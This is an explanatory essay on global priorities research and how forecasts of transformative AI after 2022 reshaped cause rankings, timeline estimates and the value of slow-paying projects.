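# How Global Priorities Research Turned Toward the AI Transition After 2022

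## What was global priorities research, and where did AI stand in it before 2023?

Global priorities research is academic and applied research on how to compare the world's problems and allocate limited resources among them so as to do the most good. Governments, foundations and individuals can't work on everything, so they have to choose which problems to work on and how to tackle them. *A research agenda for the Global Priorities Institute* (Greaves, MacAskill and colleagues, 2020) defines the field by the question of what someone should do with a fixed amount of resources if the aim is to do as much good as possible, counting a benefit the same whoever receives it. Answering that question takes some economics, to estimate what a program achieved compared with what would have happened without it, and some philosophy, to judge how much a chicken's pain or the life of someone born in 300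 years matters.

The field grew up around effective altruism (EA), a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find the ways of doing the most good and act on them. A few organizations did much of the work. The Future of Humanity Institute, a research group at the University of Oxford, advised policy-makers on how to prioritize global problems. The Global Priorities Institute (GPI), also at Oxford, opened in 2018 to bring these questions into academic philosophy, economics and psychology. Both institutes have since closed. Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving, disburses about $750 million a year, according to the 2025 post *Doing Prioritization Better*. GiveWell looks for evidence-backed charities in global health and directed $439 million in 2022. Rethink Priorities has research teams for several causes and one team that compares them. 80,000 Hours advises people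 on which careers do the most good, and ranks the world's problems to inform that advice.

### Causes, and three ways of ranking

People in EA usually sort problems into three cause areas. A cause area is a broad problem that funders and researchers treat as one unit when they allocate resources. Global health and development includes work such as handing out bednets against malaria. Animal welfare mostly concerns the treatment of animals on factory farms. Global catastrophic risks are events that could do extraordinary harm to humanity as a whole, such as engineered pandemics, nuclear war and the loss of control over advanced AI. These categories are a convention and can overlap, since a pandemic program can serve both global health and catastrophic risk reduction.

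Cause prioritization ranks whole cause areas, for example to decide whether the next million dollars should go to global health or to catastrophic risks. Within-cause prioritization ranks interventions inside one area, such as bednets and malaria vaccines. Cross-cause prioritization ranks individual interventions from different areas, such as bednets and a campaign to get hens out of cages.

Ranking whole causes is fairly quick, because there are few of them, and it helps people notice areas that nobody had thought to list. *Doing Prioritization Better* gives the example of someone who starts by listing interventions and may write down every neglected tropical disease but never think of AI. But a cause can look enormous and have few projects ready for funding, and debates about causes easily come down to conflicting intuitions. Comparisons within a single cause can rest on better evidence.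 Global health researchers, for example, can run randomized trials and measure results in years of healthy life. But they may spend years finding the best malaria program when the money would have done more good for hens. Comparing interventions across causes avoids that mistake, but requires deciding how many hens are worth a child, which trials can't settle.

By 2025 most prioritization research compared options within a single cause. *Doing Prioritization Better* estimates, mostly from staff lists, that ten organizations had about 198 full-time equivalents on within-cause work, 20 on cause prioritization and 4 on cross-cause work. GPI accounted for nearly 16 of the 20.

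### Scale, neglectedness and tractability

To rank causes without studying every project inside them, researchers used a test with three factors. Open Philanthropy devised it, and 80,000 Hours refined it with staff of the Future of Humanity Institute; the precise version is in 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact*. Scale is the good that would come of solving the whole problem. Tractability (80,000 Hours prefers "solvability") is the share of the problem that would go away if people doubled the effort on it. Neglectedness concerns how little effort the problem gets now. It matters because people take the best opportunities first, so later money tends to achieve less. The definitions are such that the three factors multiply into the quantity a donor wants:

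good done per extra dollar = (good done per share of the problem solved) × (share solved per proportional increase in resources) × (proportional increase in resources per extra dollar)

Suppose disease A destroys 10 million years of healthy life each year and receives $1 billion a year in funding, while disease B destroys 1 million and receives $10 million. If doubling the spending on either disease would solve 1 percent of the problem, another $1 billion for A would save 100,000 healthy years at $10,000 each, and another $10 million for B would save 10,000 at $1,000 each. Although B is a tenth the size of A, extra money for B would save ten times as many healthy years per dollar because B receives only a hundredth of the funding.

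80,000 Hours scores problems on a logarithmic scale, where two extra points mean ten times better, so that one can add the scores instead of multiplying. Disease A scores 10 for scale, 4 for neglectedness and 4 for tractability, for a total of 18. Disease B scores 8, 8 and 4, for a total of 20. B's two-point lead represents the same factor of ten.

The test has known weaknesses. "Malaria" will outscore "global health" because malaria is an especially promising part of it, so people can partly influence the result by choosing how broadly to define a problem. Tractability is usually the hardest factor to score, since it requires a guess about work not yet done. 80,000 Hours treats a gap of three points or fewer as a close call. It also doesn't believe the largest gaps its own scores produce, which reach a factor of 10,000.

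### Longtermism and worldview diversification

How large a problem looks depends on whom one counts. Longtermism, as MacAskill defines it in *'Longtermism'*, is the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority of our time; strong longtermism makes it *the* key priority. The argument is that future people matter as much as present ones and that there may be vastly more of them, so a tiny reduction in the risk of extinction can outweigh almost any benefit to people alive today. One objection is that the effects of our actions fade out long before the far future. Greaves and MacAskill (2021), in *The case for strong longtermism*, reply that some states of the world, most clearly extinction, persist once entered, and that we can change the odds of entering them. They are less confident in answering the objection that the case depends on tiny probabilities of enormous payoffs,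 and they acknowledge that their treatment of small probabilities may be essential to the argument.

Worldview diversification is a policy for donors who can't settle such questions. In *Worldview Diversification*, Karnofsky (2016), who co-founded GiveWell and Open Philanthropy, describes a worldview as a set of highly debatable beliefs that favor one kind of giving. GiveWell's top charity prevented the loss of a year of human life for about $100, while campaigns for cage-free hens bought the equivalent of a full year of hen life for about one cent. The campaigns do 10,000 times as much good per dollar if a hen's year matters as much as a human's, and none if hens don't suffer in a way that matters. Karnofsky proposed putting significant money behind every worldview he found highly plausible, partly because of diminishing returns. Suppose giving a worldview ten times the money does only twice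 the good, and one worldview out of ten does five times as much good as each of the others with equal funding. Putting everything into the best one yields 10 units of good, while an even spread yields 14. He adds that this reasoning fails if one worldview is better by orders of magnitude. Open Philanthropy later listed a long-termist worldview, a near-termist one that counts only humans and a near-termist one that includes animals, which is close to the three cause areas.

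### AI as one cause among several

AI fell under catastrophic risks in this scheme. An early review on GiveWell's site, *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence*, examined it as a possible problem to work on and described substantial progress in the coming decades as possible. 80,000 Hours went further and has ranked AI first since 2016, although its *Updates to our list of the world's most pressing problems* (2025) acknowledges that its profile of the problem dealt mainly with the danger that powerful AI might develop goals at odds with human interests.

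The 2016 ranking covered ten areas. According to the summary in *80,000 Hours focus area recommendations*, AI was rated over a thousand times more promising than health in the developing world, which came last. Robert Wiblin explained the scoring in his AI profile for 80,000 Hours. He put the risk of a serious catastrophe from machine intelligence within 100 years at 1 to 10 percent and annual funding at $10 million, and he estimated that doubling the effort would cut the risk by about 1 percent. These estimates gave AI 15 points out of 16 for scale, 8 out of 12 for neglectedness and 4 out of 8 for tractability.

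AI's score of 15 depends heavily on how 80,000 Hours compares extinction risk with years of healthy life. On its scale, lowering the risk of extinction by one percentage point scores 14, the same as saving a billion years of healthy life every year. Curing cancer scores 12. Someone who accepts longtermism may find that comparison reasonable, or even think it undervalues reducing extinction risk, but someone who doesn't has little reason to accept it. 80,000 Hours calls the conversions between its measures extremely uncertain and says they depend on value judgments. AI's first place in 2016 therefore depended largely on accepting longtermism.

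Even among longtermists AI had company. GPI's 2020 agenda has longtermism as its main focus, but its section on catastrophic risk gives climate change a question of its own and none to AI. AI turns up in the section on economic growth, where the agenda asks whether rapid improvements in it would raise the growth rate, next to questions about falling populations and inequality. Greaves and MacAskill, a year later, discuss AI after asteroids and pandemics. They estimate how many lives $100 would save in expectation, under three assumptions about how many people the future holds:

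| Use of $100 | 10²⁴ future lives | 10¹⁸ future lives | 10¹⁴ future lives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Further asteroid detection | 300,000 | 0.3 | 0.00003 |
| Pandemic preparedness | 200 million | 200 | 0.02 |
| Work on AI risk | 1 trillion | 1 million | 100 |
| Bednets (near-term benefit only) | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0.025 |

AI scores highest in every column and is the only one of the three long-term options that beats bednets on the smallest estimate of the future, but it also has the weakest evidence. Greaves and MacAskill start from a 0.1 percent chance of an AI catastrophe this century, well below the 5 percent median in the surveys they cite. They estimate that $1 billion of well-aimed spending would cut that risk by 1 percent, or 0.001 percentage points. The asteroid estimate rests on a telescope survey with known costs, whereas they acknowledge that no hard quantitative evidence exists for AI,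 and the 1 percent is their own judgment.

They describe a wider range of dangers than the 80,000 Hours profile does. Besides an AI takeover, they include an authoritarian country that builds superintelligence first and uses it to make its rule permanent. Writers on the subject now call this lock-in, a state in which values, laws or power structures become very hard to change. Money was still scarce. Open Philanthropy was the only major foundation with AI as a key focus area, and it spent under $30 million a year on it.

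### The "most important century"

On all of these accounts, a person could take AI seriously without rethinking the other causes on the list. If AI mattered most, it should get more money, but that didn't change how to think about malaria. *The "most important century" blog post series* (Karnofsky, 2021) made it hard to keep AI separate from the other causes in this way.

Karnofsky summarizes his argument on his blog, Cold Takes. For most of economic history, more resources led to more people, more people had more ideas, and more ideas produced more resources. This loop broke a couple of hundred years ago, when population growth leveled off and extra resources began to make people richer instead of more numerous. An AI that could do science and engineering by itself would restore the loop, because extra resources would buy more AIs, which would produce more ideas. Karnofsky calls such a system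 PASTA (Process for Automating Scientific and Technological Advancement). It is one version of transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the economy and society at least as much as the industrial revolution did. In standard growth models, a technology that fully automates innovation sends productivity to infinity within this century. Karnofsky infers that humanity could also reach the limits of what is technically possible within the century. He thinks a galaxy-wide civilization might follow, anything from a utopia to a dystopia, and that the people alive when it starts could influence which it becomes.

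For longtermists, this argument moves the decisive period from somewhere in the future to now. For people who work on nearer problems, it removes a reason to put off dealing with AI. Karnofsky writes elsewhere on Cold Takes that the wilder AI risks are not necessarily "long-run" risks that can be left until after the short-run ones. If the argument is right, AI also affects the scale and tractability of every other problem, wherever AI itself ranks among them. How long malaria will go on killing children, or how many hens will be in cages in 2060, depends partly on whether machines have taken over research by then.

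Karnofsky asked for vigilance rather than action, because many possible actions might make matters worse. He advised readers to take whatever robustly good steps they could and to put themselves in a better position to act later.

Karnofsky answers people who find the whole idea too strange to plan around by arguing that the alternatives are strange too. The economy can't grow at its present rate for even another 10,000 years, since the galaxy doesn't contain enough atoms, and if settlement of the galaxy starts 100,000 years from now, people alive today are still among the earliest who will ever live. That is a fair answer to someone who dismisses the subject out of hand, but it doesn't show that the change will come this century, and a donor choosing between bednets and AI research needs to know roughly when it will come. In 2021 Karnofsky's case for the date rested largely on comparisons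 between the computing power of AI models and that of brains, along with a survey of AI researchers whose answers implied that something like PASTA was more likely than not by 2100. He admitted that AI forecasting was not yet a field and had no expert consensus like the one on climate change.

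## Why did people come to expect transformative AI sooner, and how firm is that expectation?

Karnofsky's comparison between computers and brains came from a 2020 report by Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy. Cotra started from estimates of how much computation a human brain performs and imagined an AI model of that size. She then worked out what it would cost to train the model on the hardest tasks people do, and when that would become cheap enough for someone to do it. One uncertain input was the length of the practice tasks, which she guessed would be several hours. A model that can learn from tasks lasting seconds is far cheaper to train than one that needs tasks lasting hours.

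Cotra's *Two year update on my personal AI timelines*, from 2022, reports that the 2020 exercise gave about a 15 percent chance of transformative AI by 2036 and a 50 percent chance by about 2050. Karnofsky's summary on Cold Takes was slightly more cautious, with a 50 percent chance by 2055 and 80 percent by 2100. By 2022 Cotra had raised her estimates to 35 percent by 2036 and 50 percent by 2040.

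Much of that change came from a lower bar for transformative AI. In 2020 Cotra had imagined an AI that could do almost everything a remote worker can do, including scientific research. Two years later she thought it would be enough to automate most of the work of AI research itself. If that automation made the field ten times faster, an AI scientist that would have taken people ten years to build would take one. This is the idea behind an intelligence explosion, a rapid acceleration of AI progress once AI does much of the research. Cotra also thought that models could learn to program from short practice tasks, which made the training cheaper. One reader objected that computing power often limits AI research more than human labor does, so extra researchers might not speed it up much. Forecasters still disagree about this in 2026.

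*What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Astral Codex Ten's retrospective on the 2020 report, finds that most of the report's assumptions held up but that a date in the 2050s for transformative AI no longer looks plausible.

### ChatGPT and the case for AGI by 2030

In her 2022 post, Cotra said she was surprised that companies hadn't done more to turn language models into products, such as coding tools that people were excited about and assistants that could write emails. OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of that year and GPT-4 in March 2023, and the kinds of products she had expected began to arrive.

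In 2025, 80,000 Hours announced that it would concentrate on AI because it thought artificial general intelligence (AGI) by 2030 was plausible. AGI usually means AI that can do almost any cognitive task as well as a human expert. Five years earlier, most of the staff would have predicted a much later date. Todd set out the argument for 80,000 Hours in *The case for and against AGI by 2030*. AI companies were building larger base models, teaching them to reason, giving them more time to think and adding software that let them carry out multi-step tasks. Todd expected all four methods to keep working through 2028. Unlike Cotra, he extended recent trends and didn't need to assume anything about the brain.

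The most-watched trend came from METR, a research nonprofit. METR measures how long skilled people take to complete software tasks, then finds the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, which it calls the model's time horizon. In METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), GPT-4 has a horizon of about three and a half minutes. Horizons doubled every seven months until mid-2024 and have doubled about every four months since, or about eightfold a year.

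### The swing of 2025

Arguments based on trends can change quickly when the trends seem to change. In the 80,000 Hours podcast episode *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2025?*, Wiblin (2026) describes how an AI timeline (a forecast of when AGI or transformative AI will arrive) could shorten and lengthen again within a year.

In late 2024 and early 2025, OpenAI presented its first reasoning models, o1 and o3, which work through a problem before they answer. Sam Altman of OpenAI said his company knew how to build AGI, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic expected a "country of geniuses" in a data center within two or three years. In April, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which an intelligence explosion happens in 2027. They later added a note explaining that 2027 had been their single most likely year, but that their medians were somewhat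 later because much of the probability lay in the years after it.

By the end of 2025, opinion had shifted back toward later dates. On the forecasting website Metaculus, the date for strong AGI went from July 2031 to November 2033 over the year. Wiblin gives several reasons. Researchers had hoped that training models on mathematics and code, where a computer can check the answers, would also make them good at things like booking a flight, and mostly it didn't. More than two-thirds of the gains from reasoning models seemed to come from longer thinking, which costs money on every question. Companies could go from no thinking time to a minute, but the world didn't have enough chips to go from a minute to a hundred. The philosopher Toby Ord estimated that the new kind of training might use computing power a millionth as efficiently as the old kind. The first model behind *AI 2027* also left out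 the growing difficulty of finding improvements, and including it added one to two years to the forecast.

Even so, forecasts after the swing were not especially long. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) extended METR's task-length trend at a doubling every 170 days and projected that AI would complete month-long tasks with 80 percent reliability in about four years.

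Opinion turned again after programmers tried Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 in December 2025 and found that they could leave it to do substantial projects on its own. Wiblin (2026), in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, recorded in July, took back part of the earlier argument about cost. An analysis by Redwood Research had found that the cost of using AI for a task stayed at around 3 percent of the cost of using a human, even as the tasks got longer. Wiblin brought his own timeline forward by about a year. In January he would have been shocked to see fully automated AI research in 2027, but by July he could imagine it, and 2028 seemed plausible.

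Measurements of AI progress had changed much less than opinions about it. Wiblin's preferred indicator, the Epoch Capabilities Index, combines results from about 40 benchmarks. It rose at a fairly constant rate from 2022 to 2024 and two to three times faster from September 2024 on, including during the pessimism of late 2025. GPT-5 was on this trend, though the public considered it a flop.

Most people who made numerical forecasts of AI progress underestimated it. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scores his own and others' forecasts over 18 months. In August 2025 he forecast that AI would solve 32 percent of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. It had solved 94 percent by September. Superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting geopolitical events, did worst, along with the general public.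 These errors don't mean that their AGI forecasts are also wrong, since benchmarks measure something much narrower. Most forecasters were right that AI would have no large effect on GDP or employment by now.

### What the measurements can't settle

METR's graph became less useful just as people were relying on it most. In May 2026 METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks, and the best models had reached that level. Wiblin adds that the tasks are cleanly specified software work, which is probably what AI does best. The people in the comparison are also new to the code, and an employee who knew it well might need as little as a tenth of the time. METR's rule of thumb is that a model with a 50 percent success rate on a set of tasks always completes a third of them, sometimes completes another third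 and never completes the rest, so it could not do every task on a second try.

AI does much worse at messier work. In Stockholm, Andon Labs put an AI manager in charge of a real café. It hired two baristas and found an electricity supplier, but it ordered 120 eggs when the café had no way to cook them. After two months, the café's bank balance had fallen from $18,000 to $2,000. Wiblin calls this kind of result a move from catastrophic failure to "mere failure." Nobody has a measure that shows whether AI is improving faster at clean tasks or at messy ones, and he considers this one of the most important open questions for forecasting.

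The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, had built its forecasts on METR's horizons. In August 2026 it added two other methods, one based on company revenue and one on "uplift," the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. All three methods forecast when there will be an Automated Coder, an AI good enough that a leading company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. For the uplift method, Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, guessed that present uplift was 2, that an Automated Coder would correspond to an uplift of 20, and that uplift minus one doubles every five months. Raising that figure from 1 to 19 takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, which gives a date in the spring of 2028.

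That date is sensitive to the starting estimate of uplift. Anthropic's employees reported an average uplift of 4 in a survey, while a METR study found between 1.04 and 1.2. METR thought its own result was too low because enthusiasts were less willing to take part. Starting from 1.04, the same calculation takes almost nine doublings and gives a date of 2030. The project's three methods gave similar dates, which its forecasters found somewhat encouraging. But they chose the inputs themselves and admit they may have unconsciously favored their existing views.

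### The forecasts of November 2026

On November 5, 2026, METR published a report on Anthropic after four of its researchers had spent 11 weeks at the company. They concluded that AI progress there was running at very roughly twice its historical rate, and METR guessed that AI itself was responsible for about 80 percent of the acceleration. By contrast, Wiblin had observed in July that capabilities jumped with Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview but that progress returned to its old rate two months later. He thought the model's unusual size could explain the jump.

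Five days after the report, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* for the AI Futures Project that a Superhuman AI Researcher would probably arrive in 2027. They mean the point at which a company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. Kokotajlo, who expected this soonest among them, had previously put the chance of it happening before 2029 at 50 percent. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes Cotra, who now works at METR, as saying that some evidence "naively implies that we would reach extreme superintelligence within a year."

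There are good reasons to treat the November forecasts as tentative. METR would not have been surprised by any speed-up from 1.3 to 3 times. Anthropic redacted the most important evidence as proprietary, so outsiders can't check the estimate. Cotra herself says the discussion urgently needs more and better evidence. Mother Jones reports that even in the AI safety community, most people think the extreme risks are more likely a few years away than a few months. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi agrees with the direction of the change but puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50 percent.

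Economic arguments, summarized in Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, point toward a slower path. Ramez Naam argues that AI can still automate only short pieces of the research process, and that each gain in capability produces a smaller speed-up than the one before. Luis Garicano and Alex Imas find that every unit of AI progress has cost more than the last. Both arguments resemble the objection to Cotra's 2022 post. If computing power and the growing difficulty of the problems limit research, a company that replaced its whole staff with AI might only double its rate of progress, according to Wiblin, though he thinks the rate could also rise 10-fold or 20-fold.

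### Why the dates are hard to compare

Other forecasters give different dates, partly because they are forecasting different things. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said in December 2025 that AGI was five to ten years away, according to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026). By October 2026 he expected it in 2028 or 2029. He also acknowledged that he had chosen some of his urgent language to make governments and the public take the subject seriously. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) reports a median of 2050 among the experts on its panel. The panel's definition, given in Lee's *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* (2026), is demanding.

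| Forecast | What has to arrive, and on what condition | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | AI researchers that a company would choose over the best humans working without AI, if nobody deliberately slows progress | Probably 2027 |
| Wiblin, July 2026 | Fully automated AI research, if present trends continue | 2028 plausible, mid-2030s possible |
| Hassabis, October 2026 | AI with the full range of human cognitive abilities | 2028 or 2029 |
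| Metaculus, July 2026 | "Weakly general AI" | August 2028 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | The "first general AI system" | October 2032 |
| Forecasting Research Institute experts, June 2026 | AI that outdoes a top-tenth expert in 90 percent of non-physical work, at no more than five times the human cost, if most panelists agree before 2100 that AGI exists | 2050 (median) |

The two Metaculus dates are four years apart, although they come from the same website on the same day. An AI that does AI research could also exist for some time before AI can do most office work at a reasonable price. Someone who expects that gap to be long could accept 2027 for the first and a much later date for the second. In the discussion of his essay *Broad Timelines*, Ord defends a looser definition. He argues that people may always reserve a few remote jobs for humans, for reasons of legal responsibility or personal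 relationships, and that a definition requiring AI to do those jobs would miss what matters about the technology. Lee sees the opposite problem in the *State of AI Report 2026*, which predicts AGI in 2027 without defining it, so nobody can score the prediction.

Both forecasts are conditional. The institute's experts gave an 80 percent chance that most panelists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and their median of 2050 assumes that this happens. Their overall chance of AGI by 2050 is therefore nearer 40 percent. The AI Futures Project leaves out the possibility that companies or governments will deliberately slow the work. This is a real possibility, since Anthropic, OpenAI and Hassabis have all said they want the ability to coordinate a pause. The project's forecasts are best read as estimates of how soon the technology could arrive.

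### What an allocator can conclude

Forecasts of when transformative AI will arrive range from a year or so to several decades away, and funders can't easily dismiss either end. The short forecasts are not independent of one another. Kokotajlo partly defers to colleagues he respects when estimating how fast uplift is growing, and the forecasts revised in November rely heavily on the same METR report. The long forecasts come from a panel surveyed between April and May 2026, before that report was published, and the superforecasters in such groups have been the slowest to anticipate recent progress.

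Individual forecasters are also much less certain than their headline dates suggest. In August, Brendan Halstead of the AI Futures Project gave a 60 percent chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 and 80 percent by January 2035. That left a 20 percent chance that this milestone, which falls well short of AGI, would not arrive by then. He may have shortened his timeline since, but after the last two years there is little reason to treat any revision as final.

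Given this uncertainty, Zvi considers a plan bad if it would fail if superintelligence arrived in 2027, or if it depends on arrival that year and has no fallback. This rule doesn't settle how to divide a budget between the two cases, which depends on how much value each kind of work would lose if the early date is right.

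## How does a near date for transformative AI change the value of other work?

Work that takes a long time to produce benefits loses the most value if transformative AI arrives soon. Suppose a donor can buy bednets, which protect children within about two years, or fund basic research toward a vaccine that nobody will receive for 20. If AI transforms medicine in ten years, the nets will already have protected children, while the research may prove pointless because AI would have found the vaccine anyway. With this kind of loss in mind, 80,000 Hours advised people in every cause to consider whether to "shorten your impact-payoff horizons."

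An intervention's payoff delay is the time between paying for it and receiving its benefits. How much the delay reduces the intervention's value depends on how likely the AI transition is to come before the benefits, and on how the transition would affect benefits that arrive after it.

### The cost of delay

The AI transition is the period in which society changes from one without transformative AI to one with it, but it is simplest to treat it as a single date. Suppose that in every year it hasn't yet happened, it is equally likely to happen, and call this yearly rate h. The probability that it still hasn't happened after d years is e^(−hd). A benefit with a payoff delay of d years therefore has that probability of arriving before the transition. If it arrives later, suppose a fraction r of it survives. Then:

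expected share of the benefit = e^(−hd) + r × (1 − e^(−hd))

If r = 0, a benefit that arrives after the transition is worthless. At an annual hazard rate h of 0.02, the transition has an even chance of happening within 35 years, and a 20-year delay reduces a project's expected value by about a third. If h is 0.10, the median time to the transition falls to seven years, and the same delay reduces the project's expected value by 86 percent.

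| Yearly rate (h) | Share of a late benefit that survives (r) | A 2-year project keeps | A 20-year project keeps | Advantage of the quick project |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0 | 96% | 67% | 1.4 times |
| 0.10 | 0 | 82% | 14% | 6 times |
| 0.10 | 0.5 | 91% | 57% | 1.6 times |

At the higher rate, the vaccine research would have to be expected to do six times as much good per dollar as the nets to be the better choice. If half of a late benefit survives, it needs to do only 1.6 times as much. A donor who expects AI in seven years and thinks r is one half should therefore choose almost as if AI were 35 years away and r were zero. If the research would do three times as much good as the nets in a world without AI, it is still the better choice with h at 0.10 as long as r is above about 0.17. A better forecast of h won't settle the donor's choice without some estimate of r, which differs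 from project to project.

The formula treats a benefit as arriving all at once. Many benefits continue for years, and a near transition cuts them short even if they begin immediately. A reform that takes effect today and saves 1,000 lives a year would save, on average, 50,000 lives before the transition if h is 0.02, and 10,000 if h is 0.10. With r at zero, a permanent reform therefore loses four-fifths of its value when h rises from 0.02 to 0.10.

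A constant yearly rate is also too simple. In *Broad Timelines*, Ord divides one of Kokotajlo's forecasts by presidential term. The forecast gives transformative AI a 28 percent chance of arriving in the current term, 35 percent in the next and 13 percent in the one after that. If it doesn't arrive in the current term, the chance for the next is 35 out of the remaining 72, or 49 percent. If it doesn't arrive in that term either, the chance falls to 13 out of 37, or 35 percent. In *Effective altruism in the age of AGI*, the philosopher William MacAskill (2025) gives a reason to expect such a decline. Progress is unusually fast now because companies are devoting a growing share of the economy to AI, and that share can't grow forever. Very slow projects do better under this kind of forecast than under a constant rate, because in many of the futures where transformative AI hasn't arrived by the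 late 2030s, it won't arrive for decades.

Projects of moderate length can lose little of their value. Ord used to think he had no time to write another book, because a book takes about five years to have much effect. He puts the chance of transformative AI within five years at about one in five, so even if the book would be worth nothing in that case, it keeps about 80 percent of its expected value. He guesses that when someone's best option takes five to ten years to have its effect, it is still the best about half the time after accounting for AI, because people's best options are often several times better than their second best.

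Work on AI safety also takes time to have an effect. MacAskill considers a typical member of a university group, who is 20 and needs about three years to start contributing. Someone who joined in 2025 would start contributing in 2028 at the earliest, and would contribute almost nothing in the scenarios where transformative AI arrives soonest, which are also those that most need extra safety researchers.

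### Four ways AI can affect a cause

MacAskill thinks treating AI as one cause area confuses people. He prefers to think of it as a set of predictions about the world that bear on most things people care about. The implications for a particular cause, and so for r, depend on which of four effects AI has on it.

AI may solve the problem. If AI researchers find a cheap and complete cure for a disease soon after the transition, a human team whose cure was due a few years later adds nothing, and r is close to zero. Deaths prevented before the cure arrives still count in full, which favors work that helps people in the meantime. If the cure doesn't reach the people who need it, work on getting medicines to patients could keep much of its value.

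AI may also make the work irrelevant while the problem remains. A program that trains people for office jobs loses its point if AI takes those jobs, although the trainees still need an income. A law may have little effect if the transition takes power away from the legislature that passed it. In the extreme case, an AI takeover that killed everyone would make almost all other work irrelevant. Ord suggests that people who take later dates seriously should be less excited about approaches that depend on the details of today's world, because he expects the companies, governments and technology to have changed by 2035. Relying less on such approaches is a way to raise r.

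If AI locks in the outcome, a late benefit may be worth nothing while an early one lasts far longer than usual. *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), from Forethought, a research organization that studies the AI transition, describes one way this could happen, in which people hand control to AI systems aligned with a hastily chosen set of values. Lock-in can justify a project that is unlikely to finish in time. Suppose that two projects would do equal good in a world without AI, and that h is 0.10. One delivers its benefit in two years but has no lasting effect. The other takes 20 years and has only a 14 percent chance of finishing in time, but a lock-in would then preserve what it achieved. The slow project has the higher expected value if lock-in multiplies its value by more than about six.

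Finally, AI may become a tool for the work itself. MacAskill observes that once AI can do a particular job, an organization can employ as many AI workers as it can pay for, with no hiring round and no drop in quality as the numbers grow. A project that finishes with this kind of help may do more good than its founders planned, so r can be greater than 1. With r at 2 and h at 0.10, the 20-year project has an expected value of 186 percent of the original estimate, against 118 percent for the two-year one, so the slow project now has the advantage. Other people will have the same tool, and Forethought expects that AI could let more people develop biological weapons while also strengthening defenses against them.

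These effects can occur together. Campaigners for a new law might find AI very useful for research and drafting, but their work could still come to nothing if a lock-in happened before the vote. The cause area alone does not determine r, because two projects within the same cause may have very different values of it.

### Which timeline should people plan for?

The same work is worth different amounts in different futures, so people have to decide which futures to plan for. A less likely future can be the better choice if effort achieves more there. Forethought uses "leverage" to mean a strategy's expected impact if a given scenario comes true. The weight a scenario deserves is its probability times its leverage. If someone gives short timelines a 30 percent chance, short-timeline worlds deserve more weight than all the others combined only if the same effort does more than about 2.3 times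 as much good there (0.7 ÷ 0.3). At 10 percent, it would have to do more than nine times as much good, and at 50 percent, any advantage would be enough.

There are good reasons to think work has the most leverage if transformative AI arrives soon. Few people are preparing for that case, so an extra person makes more difference. The risk of an AI takeover is probably greater, so there is more of it to reduce. The work is also more concrete, because researchers can study the companies and systems that would be involved. In a 2026 interview with Wiblin, Ord agreed that work for short timelines is more concrete and more neglected, although he still wants a balanced portfolio. Forethought adds that people in AI safety now have close ties to the leading AI companies and might lose the influence this gives them if governments or Chinese companies took the lead. Some of the work would also keep its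 value if AI came later, since a research community formed in a hurry could move on to other problems.

MacAskill disputed the conclusion in October 2025. He argued that very short timelines would be especially chaotic and leave people "flying blind," making it harder to steer events toward a good result. Longer timelines would give a movement time to grow and people time to understand the situation better. He also argued that preventing a catastrophe is worth less if the surviving world is in a worse position to use its future well, as he thinks it would be after a sudden and chaotic transition.

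MacAskill and Mia Taylor tried to put numbers on that last argument in the Forethought note, published in January 2026. They divide the value of the future into two factors:

expected value of the future = (chance of avoiding an AI takeover) × (value of the future if there is no takeover)

The value of work to prevent an AI takeover depends on how good the future would be without one. One estimate of this is based on the assumption that nearly all the value lies in futures close to the best possible. It lists four things that have to go right to reach such a future, and the probability of each is conditional on the earlier ones having gone right.

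| Step | Taylor, AI in 2027 | Taylor, AI in 2035 | MacAskill, AI in 2027 | MacAskill, AI in 2035 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No tiny group takes nearly all power | 76% | 80% | 80.1% | 86.5% |
| No other global catastrophe | 97% | 96% | 98.5% | 97% |
| Enough people with good enough values hold power | 57% | 65% | 16% | 19.5% |
| They think well and cooperate with others | 50% | 55% | 34.5% | 41.6% |
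| Value of the future (1 = best) | 0.21 | 0.27 | 0.044 | 0.068 |

Taylor estimates that the future is worth 29 percent more if fully automated AI research arrives in 2035 instead of 2027, and MacAskill estimates 54 percent more. Cutting takeover risk by one percentage point in the 2035 world therefore does as much good as cutting it by about 1.3 to 1.5 points in the 2027 world. This raises the threshold in the earlier example, which gives a 30 percent chance to 2027 and a 70 percent chance to 2035. The 2027 world now deserves more weight only if the same effort removes about three to three and a half times as much risk there.

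These figures deserve little confidence. MacAskill and Taylor say that a slightly different model, or estimates made on another day, could easily have put the short-timeline future ahead. Their overall estimates differ by a factor of four or five, mostly because MacAskill has a much narrower view of which values are good enough. Both expect a transition in 2045 to turn out worse than one in 2035, mainly because China would be more likely to lead by then, and they think a small group is more likely to seize power in China than in the United States. The method is still useful, because an estimate of how much takeover risk people can remove is incomplete without an estimate of how valuable removing it would be.

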